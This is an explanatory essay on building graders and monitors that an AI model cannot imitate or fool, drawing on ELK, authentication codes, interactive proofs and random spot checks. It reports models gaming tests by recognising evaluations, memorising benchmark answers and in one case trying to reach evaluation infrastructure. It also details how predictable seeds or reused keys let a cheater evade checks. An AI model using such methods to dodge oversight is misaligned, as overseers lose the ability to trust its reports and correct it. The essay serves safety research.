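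As with audits, a penalty lowers this threshold. If developers impose a penalty of 8 for saying "safe" when the evaluator knows about a theft, honesty earns a higher reward once c is above 10 per cent. But the penalty might also lead a reporter to say "gone" when it assigns a theft a probability of only 20 per cent.

Here too, unpredictability isn't what helps. At c = 1 the reporter can predict the evaluator's belief perfectly, and honesty has its greatest advantage.

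*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) includes a version of the vault in code. Short Python programs may remove a "Diamond" from a list, and printed measurements, which can be wrong, indicate whether it is still there. Training a model to recognise when the diamond is really gone is easy with the true labels, but difficult without those labels for the cases where the measurements are wrong.

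People can supply some of the missing labels. In one of Christiano and colleagues' proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer answers incorrectly, so training favours a more accurate reporter. But the new reporter could be simulating a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would answer every training question as well as a direct translator, and would still miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands.

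Hidden sensors have the same limitation. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that a simulator can predict the extra readings too, perhaps with little added difficulty, and can guess where the sensors are. Some tampering might also fool every possible sensor. In an extreme example, tiny machines replace everything in the room with fakes that respond correctly to any test. In that case c is zero, and no reward based on the evaluator's belief favours the truth, however large the penalty. Honest answers to such questions would have to come from how the model generalises, which Theorem 5.2 leaves open.

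*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* uses extra sensors as an alarm instead of a source of training labels. If the vault's planner aims only to make the main camera's footage look good, it gains nothing by fooling a sensor outside its objective, so a mismatch between that sensor and the camera would reveal tampering. The alarm can still fail, because a screen far from both cameras may fool them both by accident, and a thief may deliberately fool every sensor. Commenters on the post also warn that if developers keep changing the system until the alarm stays silent, they may select a system that evades the alarm.

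### Checking for the normal reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the Alignment Research Center later turned to an approach that doesn't depend on imitation being difficult. It starts with footage of cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault. Researchers would look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it keeps predicting a diamond on camera in these cases, which might be that light keeps reaching the camera from the same stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, they would check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped in a fake or put up a screen, it doesn't, and the plan fails the check even if nobody understands how the thief did it.

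The evaluator then only needs to recognise that something unusual is producing the footage, not work out what has happened to the diamond. But the approach requires a precise definition of an explanation and a practical way to find one inside a large network. When the Alignment Research Center described the plan, it had no adequate definition and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

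## Which grading designs resist imitation at any level of compute?

A penalty on computing time works only while imitating a person takes more computing time than answering honestly, and a bigger predictor can reverse that. Cryptographers and complexity theorists invented other designs to stop forged messages and false proofs, and proved that they work even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

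A grader that flips a coin is also unpredictable at any level of compute, but honest work doesn't improve the chance of passing. A useful design has to guarantee that a response that should fail has only a small, known chance of passing, whoever or whatever wrote it.

### A tag that works once

Suppose a student carries a slip with their exam mark, from 0 to 100, from the teacher to the school office. To stop students from changing their marks, the teacher and the office share a secret key made of two random numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 100. Beside a mark of m, the teacher writes the tag

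t = a·m + b mod 101,

where "mod 101" means the remainder after division by 101. If a is 17 and b is 5, a mark of 3 gets the tag 17 × 3 + 5 = 56. The office repeats the calculation and accepts the slip only if the tag matches.

The student would like to change the 3 to a 90. Of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible keys, 101 fit the slip, one for each value of a, with b = 56 − 3a. The tag for 90 would then be 90a + 56 − 3a, or 56 + 87a. Because 101 is prime, this gives a different remainder for each value of a, so every tag from 0 to 100 is right for exactly one of the remaining keys. The student has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing correctly, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

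Mark Wegman and Larry Carter published this kind of authentication in 1981. *Security aspects of the Authentication used in Quantum Cryptography* calls it the authentication equivalent of the one-time pad. Like the pad, it needs a new key for each message. *Direct Proof of Security of Wegman-Carter Authentication with Partially Known Key* (Abidin and Larsson, 2013) explains that a forger who sees two tags under the same key may be able to work out a third.

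Suppose the teacher keeps the key, and the next week the student carries a slip with a mark of 10 and the tag 74. The student now has two equations:

10a + b = 74 and 3a + b = 56 (mod 101).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 7a = 18, where numbers are equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 101. Since 7 × 29 = 203, which leaves 1, multiplying both sides by 29 gives a = 522, which leaves 17. Then b = 56 − 3 × 17 = 5. The student can write 90 on the slip with the tag 20, the remainder of 17 × 90 + 5 = 1,535, and the office will accept it. Imitating this grader takes only a few lines of school algebra, whereas imitating the secret-key grader after a few hundred verdicts requires a hopeless search.

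Before the second slip, anyone who guessed that the office would reject a forgery would be right 100 times out of 101, so the verdict had only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The scheme was still secure because the student couldn't find the one tag that would pass. High uncertainty about verdicts is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good grader.

### Keeping part of the key

The function a·m + b needs a new key twice as long as the message, but other functions need much shorter ones. Portmann (2012), in *Key recycling in authentication*, describes a family of functions that needs a key of about 232 bits for a million-bit message with a 64-bit tag.

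Wegman and Carter also suggested keeping a and replacing only b. The new b hides the rest of the calculation, so genuine slips reveal nothing about a, however many the student sees. But Portmann points out that the student can learn about a from the verdicts on forged slips. Suppose the student receives a slip with a mark of 3 and tag t, guesses that a is 40, and changes the slip to a mark of 90 with tag t + 87 × 40. The office will accept this if and only if a is 40. Each rejection rules out one value, so after 100 rejections the student knows a.

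The chance of success within n attempts is n/101. Portmann proves more generally that if a single forgery succeeds with probability at most ε, the total error over n rounds is at most nε, and that an attack can reach this limit. With ε = 2⁻⁶⁴, a billion verdicts would give a forger with unlimited compute a chance of about one in 18 billion. Reusing part of a secret can be safe if the grader adds enough fresh randomness each time and counts the verdicts.

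### A question that depends on the truth

The tag shows that the teacher wrote the mark, but not that the student deserved it. Complexity theorists found ways to test a claim itself. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who can do only efficient calculations. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false one.

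A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one gives the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. With only 20 points, the verifier would have to try about 2.4 billion billion relabellings to check this directly. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a much shorter test:

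1. The verifier flips a coin in private to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels on the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin flip and a new shuffle.

If the claim is true, the shuffled graph matches only one of the originals, and a prover with unlimited compute can always identify it. If the claim is false, both originals produce the same shuffled graphs equally often, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

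The hidden data here is the coin flip, and the protocol is designed so that the prover can work it out when the claim is true. In that case the shuffled graph leaves no uncertainty about the flip, so the barrier is purely computational and an honest prover can overcome it. The prover's success is evidence for the claim because, if the claim were false, the graph would leave a full bit of uncertainty and the prover could only guess, however much compute it had.

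This works only if the verifier accepts one answer per coin flip. Reinforcement learning often collects several answers to the same task, and a model that could try both answers on the same shuffled graph would always get one right. Each response therefore needs its own coin flip and shuffle.

### The coins can be public

In 1986 Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that the verifier can always manage without secrets, even though secrecy seems essential to this test, where a prover who saw the coin could report it. For any interactive proof with private coins, there is another for the same kind of claim, with only two more rounds, in which the prover sees every random choice as soon as the verifier makes it.

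The method replaces the secret with a question about the size of a set. For example, a path is four points joined in a row, and a star is one point joined to three others. A path can be labelled in 12 ways and a star in 4. To make the numbers equal, we count each labelled graph once for every relabelling that leaves it unchanged. A path has 2 such relabellings and a star has 6, so each shape gives 24 items. Two different shapes therefore give 48 items, while two copies of the same shape give only 24.

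The verifier now needs evidence that the set has 48 items, and can get it without listing them.

1. The verifier picks a random function that puts every possible item into one of 128 boxes, then picks a random box, and tells the prover both.
2. The prover has to produce an item from that box and show how to get it from one of the two original graphs.

If there are only 24 items, the box contains at least one of them no more than 24/128 of the time, or about 19 per cent. If there are 48, it does so at least 30 per cent of the time. The figure doesn't exactly double because some boxes contain more than one item. Over a thousand repetitions, a prover with a false claim could expect at most about 188 successes, while an honest one could expect at least 306. The function only has to place any two items independently, as a·m + b from the marks example does.

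The verifier keeps nothing secret, but the prover must not be able to predict the challenge before committing to what is being tested. A prover who knew the function and the box before choosing the graphs could look for two isomorphic graphs that happened to put an item in that box.

An honest prover has to do more work in the public version, because it must search a set that becomes enormous as the graphs grow. But the verifier has no secret to protect, so anyone can watch the test.

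Interactive proofs also work for much more than graph problems. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that they exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That includes whether White can force a win within a set number of moves in many board games, even when there are too many lines of play to write out.

### Choosing the checks after the answer

A grader can also wait until ordinary work is submitted before choosing which parts to check. Suppose a model submits a calculation with 10,000 steps, 5 per cent of which are faulty. If the grader then checks 60 steps at random, it has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one fault.

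An imitator can calculate that 4.6 per cent exactly, along with the verdict probability p(x) of any other response it might submit, but this doesn't improve its chances because the grader chooses which steps to check after the response is final. Whether a 4.6 per cent chance is worth taking depends on the penalty. If the model had the list of 60 steps in advance, it could do those properly, invent the other 9,940 and pass every time. The grader can safely publish the list afterwards as long as it draws a new one for the next response.

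Random sampling finds widespread faults easily, but it is poor at finding rare ones.

| Faulty steps out of 10,000 | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 | 45% | About 300 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 9,500 |

A calculation with one wrong step can be as useless as one with 500, so the grader needs a check that is likely to catch a single error wherever it occurs. Bookkeepers once used a simple check called casting out nines. To check that 1,234 × 5,678 = 7,006,652, they compared remainders after division by 9, which is much quicker than repeating the multiplication. But anyone who knows the method can get around it. Swapping two digits to give 7,006,562 changes the answer by 90, which is a multiple of 9, so the check misses the error.

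Now suppose the grader waits for the answer and then picks one of the 143 primes between 100 and 1,000 at random. A wrong answer passes only if the chosen prime divides the error. The product of two four-digit numbers has at most eight digits, so if the grader rejects anything longer, the error is below 100 million and can have at most three different prime factors above 100. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 3 in 143 chance of passing, or about 2 per cent. A forger with unlimited computing power could reach that limit, for example with an error of 101 × 103 × 107, but could not exceed it.

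If the student knew the grader would use 101, passing would take almost no work. Both 1,234 and 5,678 leave a remainder of 22 when divided by 101, and 22 × 22 = 484, which leaves a remainder of 80, so the student could answer "80" and pass.

Researchers have extended this idea to whole computations. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) describes the central result, the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem. Under this theorem, a prover can rewrite any valid mathematical proof so that a verifier needs to read only a constant number of randomly chosen places in it. If the claim is false, the verifier almost always finds a problem, because the rewriting spreads any error widely.

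In principle, a weak grader could use this to check work it couldn't repeat. The main obstacle is the amount of computation the prover needs to produce the rewritten proof. Woodcock and colleagues found that speeds had improved by orders of magnitude since the first attempts, but judged that the systems available in 2022 were still limited to fairly small computations and special purposes.

### Proofs and arguments

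Complexity theorists call a test a "proof" if no prover can cheat it, however powerful, and an "argument" if it is secure only against provers with limited computing power. The tests described so far are all proofs, but small practical changes can turn them into arguments.

If the grader holds a copy of the full response, the model can't change it, whatever its computing power. But a very long calculation may be too big to send, so the model could instead send a short hash of the whole text and reveal individual steps on request. Because the hash is much shorter than the calculation, many different calculations share the same one. A model with unlimited computing power could wait for the grader's list of steps, find a calculation with the same hash in which those steps are correct, and reveal them. The hash therefore protects the grader only if finding such a calculation takes more computation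 than the model can do.

With another change, the grader no longer has to choose anything. Amos Fiat and Shamir suggested in 1986 that the prover could derive the challenge from a hash of its own message. The model would hash its finished calculation and use the result to select the 60 steps. Anyone could then repeat the check later without talking to the model. But the model can also run the check before it submits. If the list includes a faulty step, it can change a harmless detail, such as the spacing, and get a new list. With a 4.6 per cent chance of passing per try, this takes about 22 attempts on average, which any laptop could manage. Raising the number of checks to about 1,730 would cut the chance per try to 2⁻¹²⁸, which is low enough to stop any real computer but not one with unlimited compute.

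A verifier can also gain power from a second prover. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Wigderson studied a verifier that questions two provers who cannot communicate with each other. Neither prover sees the other's question, so neither can adjust its answer to fit the other's. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund later proved that an efficient verifier can use this method to check claims whose ordinary written proofs would be exponentially long.

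The two provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so the theorem would still apply if they were copies of the same model. This is an advantage over running a job on several machines and comparing the results. Woodcock and colleagues point out that such a comparison relies on failures being unrelated. Machines with the same hardware and software tend to fail together. The two-prover test relies instead on the provers being unable to communicate during questioning, which the developer must enforce.

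### Random choices from a generator

Many programs use a pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness. A grader that does this can quickly lose its guarantee against imitators with unlimited compute.

Suppose the grader picks a 128-bit seed once, uses the generator to choose 60 steps of each response, and publishes its list after each verdict. There are so many ways to choose 60 steps out of 10,000 that one list carries about 525 bits. Almost certainly, only one seed fits the first list. An imitator that could search all the seeds would then know every later list in advance. (If the grader published only its verdicts, the seed would leak more slowly, as with the secret-key grader.)

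Drawing a new seed after each response arrives prevents this. The exact 95 per cent figure still isn't guaranteed against a model with unlimited compute, because the model could search for steps that the generator rarely picks and put its faults there. For most generators, nobody has proved that such steps don't exist.

With very few possible seeds, weak spots are certain to exist. Suppose the program uses the current time in seconds as its seed, and the model can predict the time of grading to within a 100-second window. The grader then has only 100 possible lists of 60 steps to check. Together these cover at most 6,000 of the 10,000 steps, so at least 4,000 will not be checked. The model can put all 500 faulty steps among those and never get caught. Yet a developer who tested the grader on responses with 500 faulty steps in random places would find that it caught about 95 per cent of the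 responses.

### The seeds that came from a clock

A mistake of this kind can go unnoticed for decades. In 2000 the US standards institute NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that much of the internet now uses for digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied a 160-bit seed for each curve, and a hash of the seed determined part of the equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the agency did not explain where the seeds came from. The best story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Robinson's *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026) reports that nobody could later remember exactly how the agency's engineers had made the seeds, and some people grew suspicious.

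Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how an internal Claude model found the answer in less than half an hour in October 2026. The model set aside the story about the joke and guessed that the original program had used a typical random number generator of the 1990s. It tested 34 possible combinations against the published seeds and noticed that, in several of them, the top bit of each 32-bit block was always zero. One common generator leaves this pattern, which had a 1 in 5,810 chance of appearing by coincidence. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backwards to its starting value. The ten starting values it recovered were times on a computer clock, all between May 1997 and April 1998.

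Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. When started with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the program produces the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, as its 1,842nd candidate.

The seeds were 160 bits long but contained far less randomness. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and Valsorda allows for a choice among the first 16 suitable candidates from each starting time. That makes about a billion possibilities, or about 30 bits.

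This was good news for the curves. NIST had published the seeds, so there was no secret to break, but people worried that the NSA might have tried a huge number of seeds until one gave a curve with a hidden weakness. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a technique that could have done this with 70 bits of freedom, and Valsorda says 30 bits are too few for it.

If a grader's hidden data had come from this generator, an ordinary computer could have tried all billion possibilities. An imitator that knew the time of grading to within an hour would have had only 3,600 starting times to try. The search was short, but the seeds went unexplained for about 25 years because people were looking for a joke. Diffie and Hellman's assumption that the opponent knows the general system is therefore sensible for graders too. A model may guess how the program works, so the hidden data is protected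 only by the randomness that remains after a correct guess.

### How much randomness is enough

Even that remaining randomness can give a false sense of security if a developer measures only its average. Abidin and Larsson studied what happens when a forger knows slightly more about the key than they should. In the marks example, suppose that one of the 10,201 keys is more likely than it should be by 0.1 percentage points, and 100 others are slightly less likely. The entropy of the key falls by less than 0.003 bits out of 13.3. But if the student receives a slip that fits the favoured key, the chance of a successful forgery can rise from 1 per cent to

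1/101 + 101 × 0.001 ≈ 0.11.

Most slips don't fit the favoured key, so the average risk barely changes. But the student can tell which kind of slip they have before trying anything, and can wait for a good one. A model in training can't always wait, but it may recognise the favourable cases, as it might when audits are predictable. We should therefore measure the hidden data by the chance that the imitator's best guess is right, given everything it has seen by then. Cryptographers convert this chance to bits and call it min-entropy.

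The grader may need only a little randomness if it uses it well. Suppose it adds seven blank steps to the 10,000-step calculation to make 10,007, a prime number. After the response arrives, it draws a and b at random from 0 to 10,006 and checks the steps numbered a·i + b mod 10,007 for each i from 1 to 60. Any two of the chosen steps are independent of each other, though the whole list isn't. If 5 per cent of steps are faulty, this guarantees at least a 76 per cent chance of finding a fault, wherever the model puts the faults. About 360 checks raise the guarantee to 95 per cent. The two numbers together contain fewer than 27 bits of randomness, and the guarantees hold even against an imitator with unlimited compute.

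True randomness is also easy to get. Valsorda bought sets of 20 small dice at convenience stores in Taiwan, and one roll of a set gives 51.7 bits. Most computers can collect randomness much faster from physical noise in their hardware.

### The conditions

A design resists imitation at any level of compute if, for every response x that ought to fail,

P(f(x, Z) = 1 | x, D) ≤ ε,

where D is everything else the imitator has when it submits the response and ε is small. The bound has to hold for the worst such response as well as the average one, because an unlimited imitator will find the worst. Good responses also have to pass with high probability, or the grader could meet the bound by rejecting everything. For a grader that relies on hidden data, this leads to five conditions.

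1. **The hidden data is fresh.** The grader draws it for each response, after the response is final, and accepts only one attempt per draw. If it reuses any part, it needs a proved limit on how much each verdict reveals.

2. **It has high entropy.** The imitator's best guess has to be unlikely to work. A coin flip is enough for one round of the graph test only because the verifier can repeat the round with new coins.

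3. **It is independent of what the imitator has seen.** The steps that a model selects by hashing its own response look random, but the model can compute them before it submits. A reading from a clock that the model can also see fails for the same reason.

4. **The verdict uses it.** A program might choose 60 steps at random and then, because of a bug or a time limit, grade only the summary at the end. The language-model judges that ignored their reference answers had a similar fault. A developer can test for this by planting responses with known faults and submitting each one many times, with a new draw each time. If 5 per cent of the steps are faulty and the grader checks 60, it should accept the response about 4.6 per cent of the time. A much higher rate means that the checks aren't affecting the verdict or that the grader often misses the faults they reach.

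5. **It is relevant to what is graded.** The hidden data has to make bad responses fail more often than good ones. The teacher who fails a student whenever a die lands on six meets the other four conditions reasonably well, but not this one.

A developer can meet the first three conditions with a good source of randomness and a careful procedure, without knowing anything about the subject of the work. Relevance is harder because someone has to define a correct step. The casting-out check works because multiplication has an exact definition, and the remainder of a product can be computed from the remainders of its factors. Woodcock and colleagues make the same distinction for computations in general. The verifier checks that the prover ran the program it was given, not that the program does what its author wanted. If a model's task is to write a persuasive and truthful essay, a grader can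 choose sentences perfectly at random but still have no reliable test to apply to them.

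## Which barrier protects the graders used in AI safety?

Most of the work that AI developers grade has no exact test, and their graders rarely meet the conditions for resisting an imitator at any level of compute. The table classifies six of them. Its last row covers something that developers often try to hide from a model, namely whether they are testing it. (Activations are the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output.)

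| Grader | Hidden data | Absent or computable? | Fresh or fixed? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit tests for code | The test programs | Largely computable from the task description, except where tests require unstated details | Fixed | A model that can write equivalent tests or has seen the originals |
| Confidential evaluation set | The questions and answers | Answers often computable once the model sees the question | Fixed | A leak into training data, or too many reported scores |
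| Human grader | Standards, expertise and private facts | Standards learnable from past verdicts; private facts absent | Standards mostly fixed; facts differ by case | Enough past verdicts, or faults the person can't see |
| Later real-world outcome | What happens after the model acts | Absent, but partly forecastable | Fresh | The model's own influence on the outcome |
| Randomly chosen human review | Which responses a person will check | Absent | Fresh | A predictable choice, or faults that reviewers miss |
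| Grader that reads activations | The activations and the rule for interpreting them | Activations computable from the model's weights and input | Rule fixed | Training the model on the grader's verdicts |
| "Is this a test?" | Whether the situation is staged | Partly inferable from the situation | Differs by case, but the style of tests is fairly fixed | Any visible difference between tests and real use |

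### Hidden unit tests

A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and checks the result. Coding competitions and benchmarks usually show the task description, hide the tests and accept only solutions that pass all of them. A precise description determines which outputs are correct for each input, so anyone can in principle write equivalent tests.

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) measured how well a model could predict such verdicts. The study used 900 programs, some by human competitors and some by language models, for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third of the programs were acceptable, so always predicting a rejection would have scored about 67 per cent. The model had the problem and the program, and could write and run its own tests, but it had neither the official tests nor a correct solution. A fairly small model scored 71.4 per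 cent at first, and 87.4 per cent after reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs for other problems. The best model tested reached 90.8 per cent on the harder problems without running any code.

Because the training programs came from other problems, the model could learn from their verdicts what test writers usually look for, but not what these particular tests contained. Most of the improvement must have come from better use of the problem and the program, which means much of the barrier was computational. Either barrier could have caused the remaining errors.

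The model also had to support a predicted rejection with an input that makes the program fail. After training it found one for 62.7 per cent of the faulty programs in this benchmark and a second one, up from 40.6 per cent. Such an input proves that a program is wrong, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that it is right. Even a proven fault doesn't guarantee an official rejection. The second benchmark includes 1,046 programs that had passed an online judge's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. A flawless programmer would have mispredicted all of those original verdicts, much as a perfect physicist mispredicts a faulty answer key. (Deng and colleagues counted an officially accepted program as faulty if a valid counterexample broke it, so their accuracy figures don't purely measure imitation of the official judge.)

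Limits on submissions do little to stop an imitator of this kind. The 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics allowed 50 submissions per problem. The language model GPT-OSS-120B had an expected score of 385.5 when it revised its programs with advice from Deng and colleagues' trained model, which used no submissions, and 334.6 when it used feedback from the official judge. The gold-medal threshold was 361.1.

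Descriptions of everyday software tasks are less exact. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from the history of public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description left open, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for features it didn't mention. One task is to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

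A model might guess that name, but it can't derive it from the task, however much computation it uses. This part of the barrier is information-theoretic, and it makes the grader's verdicts harder to predict only by making them less fair. OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for its model, so such faults are probably rarer in the rest of the benchmark.

Once an imitator has the tests, the only remaining barrier is the computation needed to run them. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 the tests, a reference solution and the surrounding code for 200 proposed fixes, half of them correct, but didn't let it run the tests. When it had to write out how each test would proceed, its verdicts were 93 per cent accurate. In another of their examples, two fixes both seemed to print the last two digits of a year, but the file had its own function called format,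 which replaced Python's usual one and made the first fix crash. The code contained all the information needed to predict the crash, but a model that reasoned less carefully missed it.

### Confidential evaluation sets

The prompts in SWE-bench Verified leave out the tests, but the tasks come from public projects. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's researchers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks need a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the parameter was introduced around version 4.1 of the software. The training data, which is part of D, contained this information, although the visible input x did not.

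OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number. If such a model passed, a developer could not tell from the score whether it had worked out the fix or remembered it.

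An organiser who has never published the questions has better protection, but the questions are still a fixed secret. Reported scores leak information about the answers, and testing a model on a company's servers means sending the questions to that company. A model may also look for the secret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that a model in a misconfigured test tried to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, though no information leaked.

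In a test of ability, though, a capable model should be able to overcome the computational barrier. If it predicts its marks on a physics exam by solving every problem, it deserves those marks. The organiser keeps the questions secret so that memory can't explain a good score, and they only need to stay secret until the test is over.

### Human graders

People grade using different kinds of hidden information. An engineer's view of what makes code maintainable changes slowly, so an imitator can learn much of it from past verdicts, as the study of learned rubrics found. But if the engineer also knows that the customer will replace the database next month, and nobody has written this down, the imitator can't deduce it from the code.

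OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares human and AI judgements of the same material. OpenAI wanted to know how many of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, were faulty. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious ones, and two groups then examined them:

1. AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study earlier attempts, and a researcher made the final decision.
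2. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

The first group classed 200 tasks as broken and the engineers 249. When the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74 per cent of cases. The engineers and agents differed most on tests that check too little, so that incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent.

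Both groups could read the tests and the reference solution, so missing documents probably don't explain much of the gap. Judging whether a set of tests checks enough depends partly on one's standards, and the engineers' standards seem to have been stricter. The study didn't ask the agents to predict the engineers' verdicts, and agents trained on those verdicts might have come much closer. It also can't show how the two groups would have judged the 445 tasks that the filter passed over.

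Expertise can be hard to match even when a model has read most of the literature. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of a safety trial in which graders assessed reports that people had written with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic says the model is very good at literature review and computational analysis but a poor judge of novelty and of which technical details matter. The low scores don't show that the graders were hard to imitate, because a model might predict a 3 quite accurately and still be unable to write a report that deserves an 8.

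Private knowledge protects a grader only when it is relevant to the fault in the model's output. A doctor who has examined the patient can tell that a model invented a symptom, but may be unable to tell that it misreported a calculation it ran on the hospital's records.

### Outcomes that come later

A later outcome, such as tomorrow's rain gauge reading, doesn't exist when the model answers, so no leak or search can reveal it. The model may still forecast it well.

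Many outcomes, unlike rain, depend on what the model does. Suppose a museum asks a model each evening how many visitors will come the next day, and counts the forecast as right if it is within 10 per cent of the number admitted. Between 300 and 700 people turn up each day, and every number in that range is about equally likely, so a forecast of 500 is right about a quarter of the time. But the museum uses the forecast to plan its staffing. If the forecast is 200, it opens a single ticket desk, which can admit only 200 people a day, so that forecast is always right.

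This can happen without the model planning it, because training makes accurate forecasts more common and low forecasts are accurate. The outcome is fresh, but the model's response has changed its distribution, so the grader partly rewards the model for reducing the uncertainty. The museum could avoid this by setting its staffing without the forecast on a few randomly chosen days and grading only those days. That is harder when the model's job is to act. If a model manages a company's sales, next year's revenue measures its work because the work affects revenue, but any misleading promises it makes to customers affect revenue too.

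Outcomes are also only as reliable as the way they are measured. The museum's count comes from its ticket desks. In the diamond vault, one later outcome is that the cameras still show a diamond, and a thief with a good enough screen can produce that outcome even after taking the diamond.

### Randomly chosen review

Even when a model can't know which responses a person will check, it can still learn what reviewers tend to miss.

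Suppose, as before, that cheating gains 1 if nobody catches it and loses 9 if somebody does, and that people review a random 20 per cent of responses. If reviewers notice 60 per cent of invented figures, the chance of getting caught is 12 per cent, and inventing figures loses 0.2 on average. If they notice only 30 per cent of misquoted sources, the chance is 6 per cent, and misquoting gains 0.4 on average. A better random number generator would not change either result. To deter misquoting, the developer has to raise the review rate or help reviewers find misquotations. The developer first has to measure the two detection rates, for instance by planting faults of each kind.

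The selection is protected however much compute an imitator has, but the reviewers' habits are at best a secret that doesn't change. The combined grader is only as strong as its reviewers are at spotting the kind of fault they find hardest to see.

### Reading a model's activations

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent from its actions and written reasoning. They found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A grader that reads activations could add evidence that the text doesn't contain.

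In its simplest form, such a grader multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and accepts if the total is above a threshold. Developers choose the fixed numbers using labeled examples. Someone who sees only the text can't see the activations, but anyone who has the model's weights and input can compute them by running the model. The developer can keep the fixed numbers secret, but this is no different from keeping any other fixed secret.

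The argument for reading activations is instead that they may be relevant to whether a report is honest. If a model computes something different when it invents a titration reading, a grader with access to that computation can tell the invented report from an honest one that looks the same, even if the grader's verdict is predictable.

Anthropic already uses a grader of this general kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes how an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews transcripts of a model's behaviour. A judge model then scores them from 1 to 10 for various internal states, including treating the situation as a test and letting that affect a substantive choice. On this measure, Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for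 Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Both the tools and the judge can be wrong, and nobody has a record of a model's true internal states to check them against.

Using such verdicts as a training reward is risky because training changes the weights that produce the activations. The grader learned its rule from the model before this training, so the rule may not fit the model afterward. Developers can limit this problem by using the grader only for evaluation and training the model on something else.

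### "Is this a test?"

Developers stage situations to learn how a model would behave in real use. Whether a situation is real is itself hidden data. If the model can't tell staged situations from real ones, the earlier bound on changes in behaviour implies that it has to behave the same way in both.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder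 to predict. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

How well the model can distinguish tests from real use depends on how often the same thought occurs in real use, as well as on the 96 per cent figure for tests. If the thought also occurred in 96 per cent of real tasks, it wouldn't help distinguish the two. If it occurred in 5 per cent of real tasks, it would be about 19 times as likely in a test. Even then, if only one task in a hundred were a test, a task that prompted the thought would have a 16 per cent chance of being a test.

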